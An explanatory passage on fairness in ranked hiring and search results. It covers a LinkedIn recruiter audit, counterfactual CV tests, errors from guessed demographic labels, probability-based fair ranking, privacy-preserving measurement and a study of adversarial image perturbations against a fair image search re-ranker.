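Even the random order has a negative skew, because a logarithm falls more for a shortage than it rises for an equal surplus. The ranking differs most clearly from random order on the first page of the job-title searches. In the specific searches, women's share of the first page was 4.6 percentage points below their share of the pool, compared with 2.7 points in random order. The extra 1.9 points amount to about half a person on a page of 25. A gap of this size could still matter if it recurs across millions of searches, since most recruiters start at the top.

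Behzad and colleagues conclude that LinkedIn probably still adjusts its lists for demographics, because the gaps shrink further down. That inference is doubtful because, as more results are counted, the share of women must approach their share of the whole list, whatever the order. The gaps shrink the same way in shuffled lists. With strict floors, the number of women on the first page would always be less than one person, or 4 percentage points, below target. In the audit, the gap varied from search to search with a standard deviation of 9 points, the same as in random order.

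Errors in the auditors' labels are unlikely to account for this. If 5% of the labels are wrong, a list that exactly meets its target will typically appear to miss it by about two people in 100. That would bring average MinSkew over 100 places to about −0.04, much closer to zero than −0.213. But LinkedIn may have applied floors only in the full product, or applied them before Recruiter Lite hid some of the members, and the auditors couldn't check either.

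The results on race were inconclusive. White candidates had too few places near the top in some searches and too many in others. In the eight searches with almost no hidden members, the auditors found no consistent pattern. They judged the race labels too unreliable for calculating MinSkew.

### Who stays on the first page

Behzad and colleagues also repeated searches over five days and measured *churn*, the proportion of a group's members in the first k places on one day who are no longer there on a later day. In the job-title searches, 39% of the women on the first page had left it a day later, compared with 34% of the men. After four days the figures were 81% and 73%. Using a statistical model of churn since the first day, they estimated the difference between women and men at 7 percentage points over the first 25 places and 4 points over the first 50. They found no difference over the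 first 75 or 100 places, and none between racial groups at any depth.

A candidate who disappears after a day is less likely to get a message from a recruiter who works through the list slowly. But faster turnover also lets more women appear during the week, so it spreads attention over more people without necessarily reducing the total that women receive. The auditors couldn't tell whether a person dropped off the page because they had found a job, because LinkedIn was showing recruiters fresh names, or because the scores had changed. None of the measures defined above detects turnover, since each describes a single list.

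The auditors list other limits. They wrote the searches themselves, whereas real recruiters refine a search after looking at the first results. They also wanted to add invented profiles that differed in only one detail, but LinkedIn's spam and identity checks were an obstacle, and the idea raised ethical concerns. They ask LinkedIn to give independent auditors direct access to search, documentation of its re-ranking, regional demographic totals, and test accounts that real recruiters would never see.

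### LinkedIn's later policy

By the time of the audit, LinkedIn had changed its public account of fairness. *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* (Quiñonero-Candela, Jain and colleagues, 2023) divides the work into "equal AI treatment", which governs the scoring models, and "product equity", which covers features that aim at more equal outcomes.

Their test of equal treatment is *predictive parity*, which requires that among people with the same score, the same proportion turn out to be a good match in every group. They name recruiter search as one of the products it covers. Predictive parity can hold in a list with no women near the top. If the scores in the pool of ten are accurate, the order that puts five men first satisfies it.

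LinkedIn has found its models failing this test. In a feature that recommends profiles similar to the one a member is viewing, women formed more connections than men with the same score, so the model was underrating women. The team looked for a correction that didn't use gender, but none was good enough, so it decided to use gender data. The policy allows such corrections to fix inaccurate scores but not to pursue equal outcomes.

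The outcome a score predicts matters as much as the score's accuracy. LinkedIn's recruiter search estimates both whether someone is qualified and whether they will reply. *LinkedIn's job-matching AI was biased. The company's solution?* (MIT Technology Review, 2021) reports that LinkedIn found that ranking people partly by how likely they were to apply or respond referred more men than women for open roles, because men are often more aggressive in seeking new jobs. The company built a second AI program to offset the effect. A model that correctly predicts fewer replies from women satisfies predictive parity but still ranks equally qualified women lower.

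Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness. If members of a group rarely used the site in the past, the model has little evidence that they are good matches and ranks them low, which keeps it from gathering more. They suggest setting aside perhaps 5% of sessions to show people who may be qualified but for whom the model has too little data.

Re-ranking by gender belongs to the second part, product equity. In the paper's example, a search returns 80 men and 20 women, and a re-ranker ensures that each page of 20 has four women. Another such feature, the *diversity nudge*, notifies a recruiter that a gender is under-represented in the results and suggests a broader search. When LinkedIn introduced nudges in 2022, Jennifer Shappley, its head of talent acquisition, told Fortune (2022) that women tend to list soft skills on their profiles and men technical ones, so a recruiter's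 choice of skills can exclude women. Behzad and colleagues did not see a nudge in any of their searches.

It is unclear whether LinkedIn still uses representative ranking. Geyik and colleagues reported its worldwide release in 2019, but Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues call it "prior work" and do not say whether it is still running. The audit suggests that, in 2025, Recruiter Lite did not apply strict floors on the first page.

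### Changing only the demographic signals in a CV

An audit of real lists can't separate bias in the scores from real differences between candidates. A *counterfactual test* changes one demographic detail in a CV, keeps the qualifications the same and compares the two scores or ranks. Any consistent difference must then come from how the system responds to that detail. Economists have long done the same with fictitious job applications.

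A counterfactual test should examine the scoring model and not the final list, because a re-ranker fails it by design. If the system recorded W1 as a man with the same score of 0.70, the pool would have seven men and three women. DetGreedy, with target shares of 70% and 30%, would then place W1 eighth instead of third. Ranked by score alone, W1 would be sixth either way.

*A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring* (Jouanneau, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2026) tests 11 embedding models of the kind that search systems use for retrieval. The researchers, who work at Malt, a French marketplace for freelancers, had a language model write 4,019 invented profiles based on patterns in real ones, then make 669 "twins" that differed only in gendered wording, such as pronouns, job titles and grammatical endings. They ranked each version of a profile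 against the same competitors for 200 project descriptions.

The results depended on language. In English and Dutch, switching a profile's gender moved it by less than half a place on average with every model. In French, Spanish and German, the same change moved profiles by 80 to 525 places on average, depending on the model. Most of these shifts happened far below the places a recruiter would read, but the first ten changed too. With E5 base, a widely used model, only 20% of the French profiles that reached the first ten in at least one version did so in both. That model also favoured the masculine version almost every time.

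Accuracy and stability didn't necessarily conflict. The most accurate model, Arctic Embed v2, showed little consistent preference for either gender, although French, Spanish and German profiles moved by more than 100 places on average. Stability can also be misleading. A smaller English-focused model never changed the first ten places in Spanish, possibly because it couldn't process Spanish grammar well enough to detect the difference.

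These figures mostly measure the effect of grammar. The twins didn't differ in first names or career gaps, and in English they differed by only a few pronouns, so the near-perfect English results don't show that a model ignores gender. A vendor that tests its system in English and sells it in France could also miss the problem.

Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, tested more characteristics but fewer people. Most of the researchers work for ManpowerGroup, a recruitment company. They used language models to write 100 neutral CVs and nine variants of each, which added signals about sex, age, place of residence, language or disability. They ranked every version for five jobs and calculated nine measures, including a version of the four-fifths rule. Of 90 checks, 86 passed, four were flagged for investigation and none failed.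 Three of the four flags were for low NDCG, and one of those three was for the neutral CVs, so it has nothing to do with bias.

Passing these checks does not rule out substantial changes to the shortlist. On a list of 100 candidates from which the recruiter would take ten, adding a demographic signal changed scores by less than 0.01 but moved candidates four to five places on average. Between 8% and 16% of the original top ten dropped out, depending on the variant. One check allows up to 5% of candidates to move into or out of the top ten. With 100 candidates, that is five moves, so a quarter of the shortlist could change and the check would still pass.

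Yashwant and colleagues set most of the thresholds themselves and describe the results, which come from a single run, as an illustration rather than a finding about any deployed system. All nine variants added a demographic signal, so there was no control with an equally small but irrelevant edit, such as a sentence about a hobby. The candidates' movement might therefore reflect bias against a group, or only a ranking that is sensitive to any change in wording.

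## When group labels are wrong or guessed

Every floor in the earlier sections relies on a group label for each candidate. If the labels are wrong, a list can meet every floor according to the system's records while women hold fewer places than the operator intended. Few job platforms have gender data for every candidate, and most have race data for only a small minority of candidates, so operators often guess the missing labels from names, addresses or photographs.

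### Why systems guess

People often leave demographic questions blank, and some companies aren't allowed to ask them. *Hidden or Inferred* (Olulana, Cachel and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of US consumer lenders. The law forbids them to discriminate but largely prohibits them from collecting the sensitive demographic data they would need to check whether they do. In *Mitigating Bias in Set Selection with Noisy Protected Attributes*, Mehrotra and Celis (2021) note that the federal agency that checks these lenders estimates borrowers' race from surname and address, and that job platforms, including LinkedIn, infer members' demographics from data about other members.

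Race is the hardest label to get. LinkedIn engineers Badrinarayanan, Jain and colleagues (2024) report in *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* that only about 6% of the site's US members have stated their race, and that those who have are not a random sample of US members.

The usual American method for guessing race is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which the RAND Corporation developed. It starts from census figures on how people with a given surname describe their race, then adjusts them for where the person lives:

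P(group | surname, area) is proportional to P(group | surname) × P(area | group).

Suppose 60% of people with some surname are White and 40% are Black, and a postcode is home to one in 10,000 of the country's White people and four in 10,000 of its Black people. Multiplying gives 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for White and 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 for Black, so a resident with that surname has a 73% chance of being Black. The address can outweigh the name, as in LinkedIn's illustration, where an invented person called Johnson in a Puerto Rican postcode has an 89% chance of being Hispanic.

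The BISG formula assumes that surname and address are unrelated within each racial group. Badrinarayanan and colleagues point out that this is often false, for example where Korean Americans with the surname Kim cluster in Los Angeles's Koreatown. They also cite findings that BISG is less accurate for younger people.

BISG gives a probability for each group, but most fair ranking algorithms need a single label. An operator who labels everyone with their most likely group will mislabel 27% of the people in the example. *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes an advertising system that avoids labeling individuals. It collects the surnames and postcodes of the people who saw each ad and converts them in batches into totals by race.

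### How good the guesses are

Gender is easier to guess than race because many first names are given almost entirely to one sex. Olulana and colleagues tested three commercial services on lists of people whose sex they knew: US professional basketball players, criminal defendants from the COMPAS data, and finishers of the 2019 Boston Marathon.

| People | Service | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
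| 992 basketball players | Gender API | 94% | 4% | 2% |
| | Behind the Name | 75% | 1% | 24% |
| | Namsor | 40% | 0% | 60% |
| 1,257 defendants | Gender API | 90% | 6% | 4% |
| | Behind the Name | 72% | 3% | 25% |
| | Namsor | 40% | 1% | 59% |
| 5,226 runners | Gender API | 96% | 3% | 1% |
| | Behind the Name | 82% | 2% | 16% |
| | Namsor | 40% | 0% | 60% |

Namsor was almost never wrong when it returned a label, but a re-ranker needs a label for everyone. Olulana and colleagues assigned everyone whose label was unknown to the disadvantaged group, so that no member of that group would miss out. Among the basketball players that group was women, and the rule labeled 464 men as women, an error rate of 47%. The unknowns may also be unevenly split between groups. Behind the Name returned no label for about 37% of the female players but only 20% of the male ones.

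Errors in guessing race mainly affect minorities. In *When Fair Ranking Meets Uncertain Inference*, Ghosh, Dutt and Wilson (2021) tested name-based tools on North Carolina voter records, which list each voter's race, and found that the tools tended to label minority voters as White. DeepFace, which works from photographs, tended to label women as men.

A tool's reported confidence can also be misleading. In *Fair Ranking with Noisy Protected Attributes*, Mehrotra and Vishnoi (2022) used two such tools on the names of chess players. Of the players the tools rated more than 75% likely to be non-White men, only 31% were.

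### One wrong label in the pool of ten

Suppose the system's records list M3, who scored 0.85, as a woman. DetGreedy keeps its targets of 60% men and 40% women and places M1 and M2 as before. At the third place, women are below their floor, so it picks the highest scorer with a female label, who is now M3.

| Place | Candidate | Score | Label | Women required | Women by label | Actual women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
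| 1 | M1 | 0.95 | man | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | M2 | 0.90 | man | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | M3 | 0.85 | woman | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | M4 | 0.80 | man | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | W1 | 0.70 | woman | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The list is feasible according to its labels, but given the candidates' true groups it breaks the floor in the top three, top four and top five. W2 loses her interview to M4, and W1 drops from third place to fifth. Utility rises from 4.05 to 4.20 and NDCG from 0.964 to 0.992 because the list is closer to the order by score, so an operator who watches those quality measures has no reason to suspect an error.

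The opposite mistake is harder to notice. If the records list W1 as a man, DetGreedy returns M1, M2, W2, M3, W3. The list has two women and meets every floor, but W1, the strongest woman in the pool, loses her interview to W3, who scored 0.10 less. Even an auditor with correct labels would find nothing wrong by counting the women on the list.

Even a low rate of wrong labels can make the floor fail often. Suppose each man has a 10% chance of a wrong label and every woman's label is right. A single mislabelled man among M1 to M5 takes a woman's place, because all five outscore W1. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9⁵, so the shortlist has fewer than two women 41% of the time. The places meant for women go to the highest scorers labelled female, and where men have higher scores, those people are disproportionately mislabelled men. Errors therefore do the most damage where the gap between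 the groups' scores is widest, which is also where the floor changes the selection most.

### Guessed labels on real rankings

Ghosh and colleagues measured this damage in simulations and on three real lists. They re-ranked with DetConstSort, partly because it provably meets its floors for any number of groups and partly because they wanted an algorithm from a working system. But Geyik and colleagues report deploying DetGreedy, not DetConstSort, at LinkedIn. The difference probably matters little, since both algorithms enforce the same floors on the same labels. With M3 mislabelled, DetConstSort returns the same five people in the same order as DetGreedy.

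Each simulation generated three or four groups of 1,000 people with random scores, then re-ranked the first 300 places using one of six sets of target shares. The group labels ranged from 10% to 100% accurate. Fairness fell steadily as the labels became less accurate, whether measured by places (NDKL) or by attention. With inaccurate enough labels, some re-ranked lists were less fair than the original lists. NDCG hardly changed. Every group had the same distribution of scores, so a mislabelled person was no more likely than anyone else to be a top scorer. The simulations may therefore understate the harm in a pool where one group scores lower.

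The real lists were 3,251 chess players ordered by international rating, 3,308 US startup founders ordered by the early funding they had raised, and 1,115 equestrian athletes ordered by their sport's ranking. Ghosh and colleagues grouped the people in each list by gender and race combined. People had stated their own gender, and three crowd workers judged each person's race from a photograph. The team re-ranked each list once with these labels as a benchmark, then with guesses from four sets of tools. Three sets used names, pairing Genderize for gender with EthCNN, Ethnicolr or NamePrism for race. The fourth used DeepFace for both.

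In the chess data, all the rankings with guessed labels were much less fair than the benchmark, and the one that used EthCNN was less fair than the uncorrected ranking. EthCNN labelled 15 White men and two Asian men as Hispanic men, and three Hispanic men as White. The men wrongly labelled Hispanic took places meant for Hispanic men, who ended up with a smaller share than in the original list. (The paper's results describe this case in the chess data, but its discussion places it among the riders.) The tools also labelled several high-scoring Asian men as women, so the algorithm did less to move real women up, and women received less attention than before any correction.

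The founders' list was already close to fair, so there was little room to make it fairer. All five people whom the tools labelled as Hispanic men were White or Asian. NamePrism mislabelled three high-scoring Black men as Asian or White, and DetConstSort then moved two low-scoring Black men to very high positions to fill the apparent gap. Black men ended up over-represented, but the men who moved up were not the strongest Black candidates.

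For the riders, guessed labels brought the list much closer to the benchmark on average. Asian men still had too few places with every tool except NamePrism, which correctly labelled six of the seven. Some White women benefited because a tool had labelled them as Asian men.

These case studies show convincingly that guessed labels can harm a group that the original list treated fairly. They are weaker evidence of how often this happens, because several results depend on a few people. Crowd workers' judgements are also an imperfect standard, as the disagreements between LinkedIn's auditors showed. When a name suggests one race and a face another, the name-based tool may be right.

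Ghosh and colleagues advise developers not to feed guessed labels to a fair ranking algorithm unless the guesses are extremely accurate.

### Counting probabilities instead of labels

Much of the harm comes from turning a probability into a definite label, so Mehrotra and Celis propose using the probability itself. Suppose a name service gives M3, a man, a 70% chance of being a woman and is certain about everyone else. An algorithm that uses the likeliest label counts him as one woman, so the list M1, M2, M3, M4, W1 appears to meet a floor of two women. Mehrotra and Celis's method counts him as 0.7 of a woman, so the same list has an expected 1.7 women and falls short. The best selection that meets the floor is then M1, M2, M3, W1, W2, which is also what correct labels would give.

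In general, let qᵢ be the probability that candidate i belongs to a group, and let xᵢ be 1 if the system selects the candidate and 0 otherwise. The method maximises total score subject to

floor − δn ≤ Σ qᵢxᵢ ≤ ceiling + δn for every group,

where n is the number of places and δ is a small tolerance. Finding the best whole-number solution is NP-hard, so the algorithm first allows fractions, which makes the problem a linear program. With p groups, the solution has at most p candidates with fractional values. The algorithm selects all of those too, so the shortlist may exceed its intended size by up to p people.

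Mehrotra and Celis prove that, with high probability, the total score is at least as high as that of the best selection made with correct labels, and each group's count misses its bounds by at most p + 2δn. This guarantee is too weak to be useful for short lists. With two groups and 90% confidence, it allows a miss of about 75 places in a list of 100, and about 7% of the list when there are 10,000 places. Real errors should be much smaller than these limits. If each guess is independent of the others, the number of women among 100 people typically differs from its expected value by five or fewer.

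One of their simulations shows how a floor based on guessed labels can backfire. A minority makes up 40% of 500 candidates, both groups' scores follow the same distribution, and the operator wants 100 people, half from each group. The system mislabels some candidates, so 40% of those labeled as minority belong to the majority, and 10% of those labeled as majority belong to the minority.

Selecting by score alone gives about 40 minority candidates. An equal split by label takes 50 people labeled as minority, of whom 30 actually are, and 50 labeled as majority, of whom five are actually minority candidates. The total is 35, about five fewer than selecting by score alone, although the rule is meant to help the minority. Using each candidate's probability of belonging to the minority instead of a label brought the number to at least 46.

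The probabilities must also take the score into account. If men tend to score higher, a high scorer labelled as a woman is more likely than a low scorer to be a mislabelled man. In another simulation, Black candidates had unfairly lower scores and the team flipped some of the race labels at random. As the errors increased, a version that gave everyone with the same label the same probability lost most of its fairness advantage over ranking by score alone. The full method, which uses the score, stayed close to its target even when half the labels were wrong.

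Mehrotra and Celis also drew 1,000 surnames from the US census, gave each person an income typical of their race as a score, and tried to select 100 people with equal numbers from four racial groups. On a scale where 1 is perfectly balanced, selecting by score reached 0.28, selecting equal numbers by each person's most likely race reached 0.79, and their method reached 0.89. Achieving the best balance lowered the total score by up to a third. The test favoured their method because they drew each person's race from the same surname probabilities that they gave to the algorithm. In a test on image search results, where a face classifier supplied somewhat inaccurate probabilities, the method reached 0.86, against 0.48 for selecting by score.

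### Probabilities in every prefix

A ranked list is harder because its first few positions hold too few people for errors to average out. If every candidate is equally likely to be a man or a woman, the first two will be of the same sex half the time however the list is ordered, so no algorithm can guarantee one of each.

Mehrotra and Vishnoi therefore make the tolerance smaller further down the list. Their program caps the expected number of people from each group in the first k places, with a margin proportional to 1/√ceiling. For equal shares, the margin falls roughly as 1/√k. The algorithm first solves the problem with fractions allowed, which gives a table of candidates and places like Singh and Joachims's. It then uses randomised rounding to turn the table into one ranking.

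The resulting list provably stays within the margins with high probability, and its utility is provably close to the best that any ranking with slightly tighter margins could reach. There is also a proof that no method can do much better. For a page of 25 with equal shares for two groups, there are cases in which no method can guarantee with 90% probability that a group stays within 19% (about two people) of its ceiling.

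Their guarantee is far looser than this limit. For the same page, its formula allows a group more than 20 times its ceiling, which every list satisfies. The researchers replaced the formula with a margin of about 1% in their experiments, so the case for using the method on short lists depends on how well it performed in those experiments.

They ranked 25 people or images from sets of 500 and scored each ranking's fairness, giving higher places more weight. A score of 1 is the most fair. The comparison included DetGreedy, which Ghosh and colleagues did not test.

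| Data | Ranking by score | DetGreedy with guessed labels | Counting probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated, more label errors for the minority | 0.75 | 0.68 or less | 0.81 |
| Image search results, gender guessed from faces | not stated | 0.77 or less | 0.81 |
| Chess players, gender and race guessed from names | lower than the others | 0.61 | 0.67 |

On the generated data, DetGreedy with wrong labels did worse than no correction. On the chess data it did better than no correction, unlike DetConstSort with EthCNN's labels in the 2021 study, probably because the targets differed. Mehrotra and Vishnoi asked for equal shares among four groups in a list that was 82% White, so even poor labels moved the list closer to the target.

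Both methods assume that errors are independent across candidates. That is true when a company flips some labels at random to protect privacy, because it controls the randomness. It is doubtful when a service guesses gender from names. Suppose a search returns 20 people from a country whose names the service can't interpret, and the service gives each a 50% chance of being a woman. If the 20 were a random mixture, there would usually be between eight and 12 women. But if the job attracts mostly men in that country, nearly all of the guesses are too high, and the list can fall far below its floor. The assumption also fails if candidates choose false labels to gain a place (see the next section).

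An operator can reduce these errors by calibrating the tool. For example, the operator can collect people to whom the tool gives a 70% to 80% chance of being a woman, check how many are women, and correct the figure. The check has to use the kind of candidate the system will rank. In the image experiment, Mehrotra and Vishnoi calibrated the tool on images from all occupations but used it only on those from strongly gendered ones. More than 75% of the images to which it gave a 25% to 50% chance of showing a man did show one.

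### Fairness in training or in re-ranking

An operator could also build fairness into the scoring model and hope that this depends less on labels. Olulana and colleagues compared this approach with re-ranking. For fairness in training they used DELTR, which penalises a model for giving one group less exposure. For re-ranking they applied DetConstSort to the scores of an ordinary model. They trained all the models on data without label errors, then flipped the sex labels of between 0% and 100% of the people to be ranked. They used data on law students as well as the three lists in the earlier table.

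Re-ranking held up better than DELTR, with little change in exposure as label errors increased. DELTR had learned to raise the scores of people labeled as disadvantaged, so disadvantaged people with the wrong label lost that help. On three of the four datasets, its exposure became less equal as errors increased. The team concluded that using a fair method with guessed labels is better than ignoring group labels if no more than about 10% of the guesses are wrong. On some measures, it was still better with up to 15% or 20% wrong.

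Some of this robustness comes from the researchers setting DetConstSort's targets to the group shares in the guessed labels, not the true shares. If every label in the pool of ten is wrong, the system counts six women and four men, sets a 60% target for "women", and returns exactly the list that correct labels would give. An operator who takes target shares from an outside source, such as a workforce survey, doesn't get this protection. If only M3 is mislabeled, recalculating the shares gives 50% for each group and the list M1, M3, M2, W1, M4. W1 moves up to fourth, but the shortlist still has only one woman.

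Re-ranking can also look stable as label errors increase because it changed the list little to begin with. On three of the datasets, the uncorrected list had an NDKL similar to that of the re-ranked lists at every error rate, and in the basketball data the uncorrected list did better. The study covered only sex, with two categories, so it doesn't show how the approaches compare for race, which has more groups and is guessed less accurately.

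*Preserving AUC Fairness in Learning with Noisy Protected Groups* (2025) studies models that learn to rank positive cases above negative ones equally well in every group. It notes that earlier methods for this goal assumed correct group labels. *Quantifying Query Fairness Under Unawareness* (2025) covers how to measure the fairness of search results when group labels are missing.

### Asking people

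Ghosh and colleagues think asking candidates for their group labels is better than guessing, but they attach conditions. The categories on the form determine who can benefit, so a form with two genders leaves some people out. The operator must also decide whether to record how people identify themselves or how others perceive them. Airbnb studies perceived race because hosts who discriminate act on what they see in a guest's profile. If people are reluctant to answer, or someone could misuse the answers, Ghosh and colleagues think designers should ask whether an algorithm should rank those people at all.

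Even honest answers can mislead when only some people give them. Suppose 100 women apply for a job and 20 get interviews. All 20 state their gender afterwards, but only half of the 80 rejected women do. The recorded interview rate for women is then 20 out of 60, or 33%, instead of 20%. LinkedIn considered correcting its 6% sample statistically but decided the results would not be reliable enough to act on. It also rejected inferring race from members' affiliations because it did not want to assign anyone a race.

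LinkedIn's system instead combines the survey answers with BISG. When a team wants to test a model, the system computes each member's probabilities on demand, encrypts them immediately and decrypts only the group totals. The people running the test and the model's owners exchange only encrypted data. Random noise in the survey answers makes it hard to work out one person's answer from the results of several tests. LinkedIn does not store the individual estimates or use them to change how its systems treat a member, and members can opt out. The system can therefore show that a model works worse for one group, but it can't supply labels to a re-ranker.

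### Counting without seeing the answers

*Co-designing for Compliance* (He, Baranowska and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol for European recruiters, designed with lawyers and the Spanish job platform InfoJobs. European data protection law treats consent requested by an employer as suspect, because applicants may fear the consequences of refusing. An independent third party, such as a research centre, therefore asks for consent instead, ideally after candidates have heard the outcome of their application.

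The protocol works as follows:

1. The candidate follows a link to the third party's page, which identifies them only by a code, and may state a gender, ethnicity or other characteristic. The third party turns the answer into a number, or into a dummy value if the candidate declines.
2. It adds a random number to the answer and sends the sum to the recruiter. It keeps the negative of the random number and deletes the original answer. If the answer is 2 and the random number is 57, the recruiter stores 59 and the third party stores −57.
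3. To calculate a fairness measure, the two parties run a joint encrypted computation. It adds the pairs of numbers, checks which group each result belongs to, combines this with the recruiter's scores or decisions, and leaves out the dummy values.
4. The computation reveals only group totals, such as the share of women among those interviewed.

As long as the two parties don't pool their numbers, neither can recover an answer, and the recruiter can't tell who declined. Unlike methods that add noise to the results, the protocol gives almost exact figures, which matters when a vacancy has few applicants.

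InfoJobs built a demonstration that processed about 1.8 million applications to 8,429 vacancies in 46 minutes, which is good evidence that the computation is practical for a large platform. The demonstration didn't test whether candidates would disclose their age and gender when asked, because it used data they had already given InfoJobs, which also acted as the third party.

Interview rates for small groups remain uncertain even when every answer is true. If 20 candidates from a group answered and 30% of them got an interview, the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 10% to 50%. He et al. recommend showing such intervals on the recruiter's dashboard and setting a minimum number of answers.

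Such protocols measure results after the fact, but enforcing a floor requires a label for each candidate before the list appears. Even running the re-ranker under encryption would not keep the labels private, because anyone who saw the pool of ten before and after re-ranking would see W1 move from sixth place to third and could conclude that the system had recorded her as a woman.

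## When someone sets out to defeat the constraint

The label errors described so far were accidents, but a person who gains from a wrong label can also cause one deliberately, by stating a false group or altering the material from which the system guesses it. An attacker can also reword the search so that a correction no longer applies, without changing any labels. Researchers have tried altered photographs and reworded queries on image search engines. Neither of the two main studies documents an outsider attacking a hiring platform.

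### Candidates who state a false group

Asking candidates for their group avoids the errors of guessing but relies on honest answers. In the pool of ten, M4 loses his interview under a 40% floor for women. If he registers as a woman, DetGreedy returns M1, M2, M4, M3, W1. M4 rises from sixth place to third, and W2 loses her interview.

M1 has nothing to gain from the same lie. Men just below the cut-off, such as M4 and M5, have the strongest incentive to tell it. Counting probabilities instead of labels is a poor defence, because many people have the same motive, so their false labels are not independent errors. These incentives follow from the arithmetic and are not evidence that applicants often lie about their group.

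### A re-ranker that never labels anyone

An operator might hope to avoid the problem by not labelling candidates at all. Karako and Manggala (2018), in *Using Image Fairness Representations in Diversity-Based Re-ranking for Recommendations*, describe a method of this kind that they developed at Shopify, the e-commerce company. It re-ranks photographs as follows:

1. An image-recognition network converts each photograph into an embedding of 2,048 numbers.
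2. The method averages the embeddings of a small labelled sample, here 291 photographs of men and 458 of women. This gives one reference point for each group.
3. It measures how far every other photograph lies from the two reference points. Two photographs with similar pairs of distances count as demographically alike.
4. It fills the list one place at a time, choosing the photograph with the highest value of λ × relevance + (1 − λ) × difference. The difference compares a photograph with the one most like it already on the list.

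Suppose the list contains one photograph, at distance 8 from the men's average and 12 from the women's. A candidate at distances 8.5 and 11.5 differs from it by 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and a candidate at 12 and 8 differs by 4 + 4 = 8. In their main example, Karako and Manggala set λ to 0.14, so a unit of difference counts about six times as much as a unit of relevance.

They tested the method on 3,249 stock photographs. For one query, the ten most similar photographs all showed men. After re-ranking, half the people were women and nine of the ten photographs were still relevant. When they used only a tenth of the labelled sample, seven of the ten were relevant.

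The method has no target share, so it can't guarantee one. Over 638 test queries, women made up 65% of the people shown, although Karako and Manggala treat 50% as ideal.

### The attack on a fair image search engine

Ghosh, Jagielski and Wilson (2022), in *Subverting Fair Image Search with Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, built an image search engine, added Shopify's re-ranker and attacked it. Their hypothetical attacker runs a website whose images the engine collects, and can alter those images beforehand. The attacker can't change the engine's training data, see the rest of its index, or find out which ranking model or fairness method it uses.

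The alterations are too slight for people to notice, but they cause software that guesses gender and race from faces to put the person in the wrong group. The team developed them against two publicly available tools of this kind rather than the re-ranker, but they misled the re-ranker too, since changes that fool one image model often fool others.

The test used 8,692 photographs, each showing one person. Crowd workers had judged each person's gender and whether their skin was light or dark. Light-skinned men appeared in 5,216 photographs, light-skinned women in 2,536, dark-skinned men in 714 and dark-skinned women in 226. The three queries, "tennis player", "person eating pizza" and "person at table", returned 131, 75 and 124 images respectively. The team altered between 20% and 100% of each query's images and examined the top 10 to 50 results.

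They measured representation by skew without the logarithm, and attention by a formula that gives first place 36% of the total and each later place 64% as much as the one before. For each measure, they calculated the percentage change from the re-ranked list with no altered images, then subtracted the change for the group that did worst from the change for light-skinned men.

Altering a fifth of the images (15 for the pizza query) widened the attention gap in favour of light-skinned men by about 30%. Altering all of them widened it by more than 50% at some list lengths. NDCG never changed by more than 0.7%, so an operator who monitored relevance would not have noticed the attack.

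The attack had the most effect at the top of the list. The representation gap shrank as the list got longer, but the attention gap didn't, because this formula assigns 74% of the attention to the first three places.

The results held for three image models, both guessing tools and four versions of the attack, which is good evidence that this kind of re-ranker can be fooled. The size of the effect is less certain because comparing light-skinned men with the worst-off group can exaggerate the gap when that group has few images, and no dark-skinned women appeared among the first 40 tennis players. The effect also varied by query and was largest for tennis players, where light-skinned people had the biggest lead in relevance before any re-ranking.

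Ghosh and colleagues also attacked DetConstSort, LinkedIn's label-based algorithm, when it was running on guessed labels. The attack made no difference, but only because the guesses were so poor that the lists were already unfair.

### Why errors in both directions helped the majority

Four versions of the attack helped light-skinned men by about the same amount. One made dark-skinned men look light-skinned to the software, and another did the reverse. A third made everyone look like a light-skinned man, and a fourth made light-skinned men look like members of any other group.

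The pool of ten shows how this can happen. The table is for an operator who takes the target shares from the recorded labels and re-ranks with DetGreedy.

| Records | Women's target share | First five places | Women among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 40% | M1, M2, W1, M3, W2 | 2 |
| M3 listed as a woman | 50% | M1, M3, M2, W1, M4 | 1 |
| W1 listed as a man | 30% | M1, M2, M3, W2, M4 | 1 |
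| M6 listed as a woman | 50% | M1, W1, M2, W2, M3 | 2 |

If the records list W1 as a man instead, three of the ten candidates appear to be women, rather than four. Women's target share drops to 30%, and the floor over five places drops from two to one. As before, M3 takes one of the women's places and utility rises, here from 4.05 to 4.15.

The last row of the table is an exception to Ghosh and colleagues' claim that errors in either direction always harm the minority. M6 scores too low to take a woman's place, but his false label raises the women's target, so W1 and W2 move up to second and fourth. An attacker who alters images without regard to their scores will mislabel some top scorers, and those errors harm the women.

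The shrinking target also doesn't quite explain the experiment, because Shopify's formula has no target share. More likely, an altered picture of a dark-skinned man looks more like the pictures already on the list, so he loses the bonus for being different, while a light-skinned man whose picture is altered gains it. Light-skinned men end up higher under either explanation.

### Rewording the search

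The other study concerns Google's image results for occupations, which researchers had criticised for years. *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* (Kay, Matuszek and Munson, 2015) compared image results with the real workforce. Women made up 11% of the first 100 images for "CEO" but 27% of US chief executives, according to the University of Washington (2015). *Gender and Jobs in Online Image Searches* (Lam, Broderick and colleagues, 2018) checked 105 occupations and found that women were 10% of the people in images for "chief executive" but 28% of those in the job. *An Image of Society* (Metaxa, Gan and colleagues, 2021) found little overall improvement since 2015.

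By then, Google's results for the single word "CEO" had become more balanced. Feng and Shah (2022), in *Has CEO Gender Bias Really Been Fixed?*, tested whether the improvement persisted after a small change in wording. They searched for ten occupations, with and without the words "United States", on Google, Baidu (China), Naver (South Korea) and Yandex (Russia). They collected up to 200 images per search, more than 18,000 in all. Amazon's face-analysis software labelled gender, and crowd workers did so where the software found too few faces.

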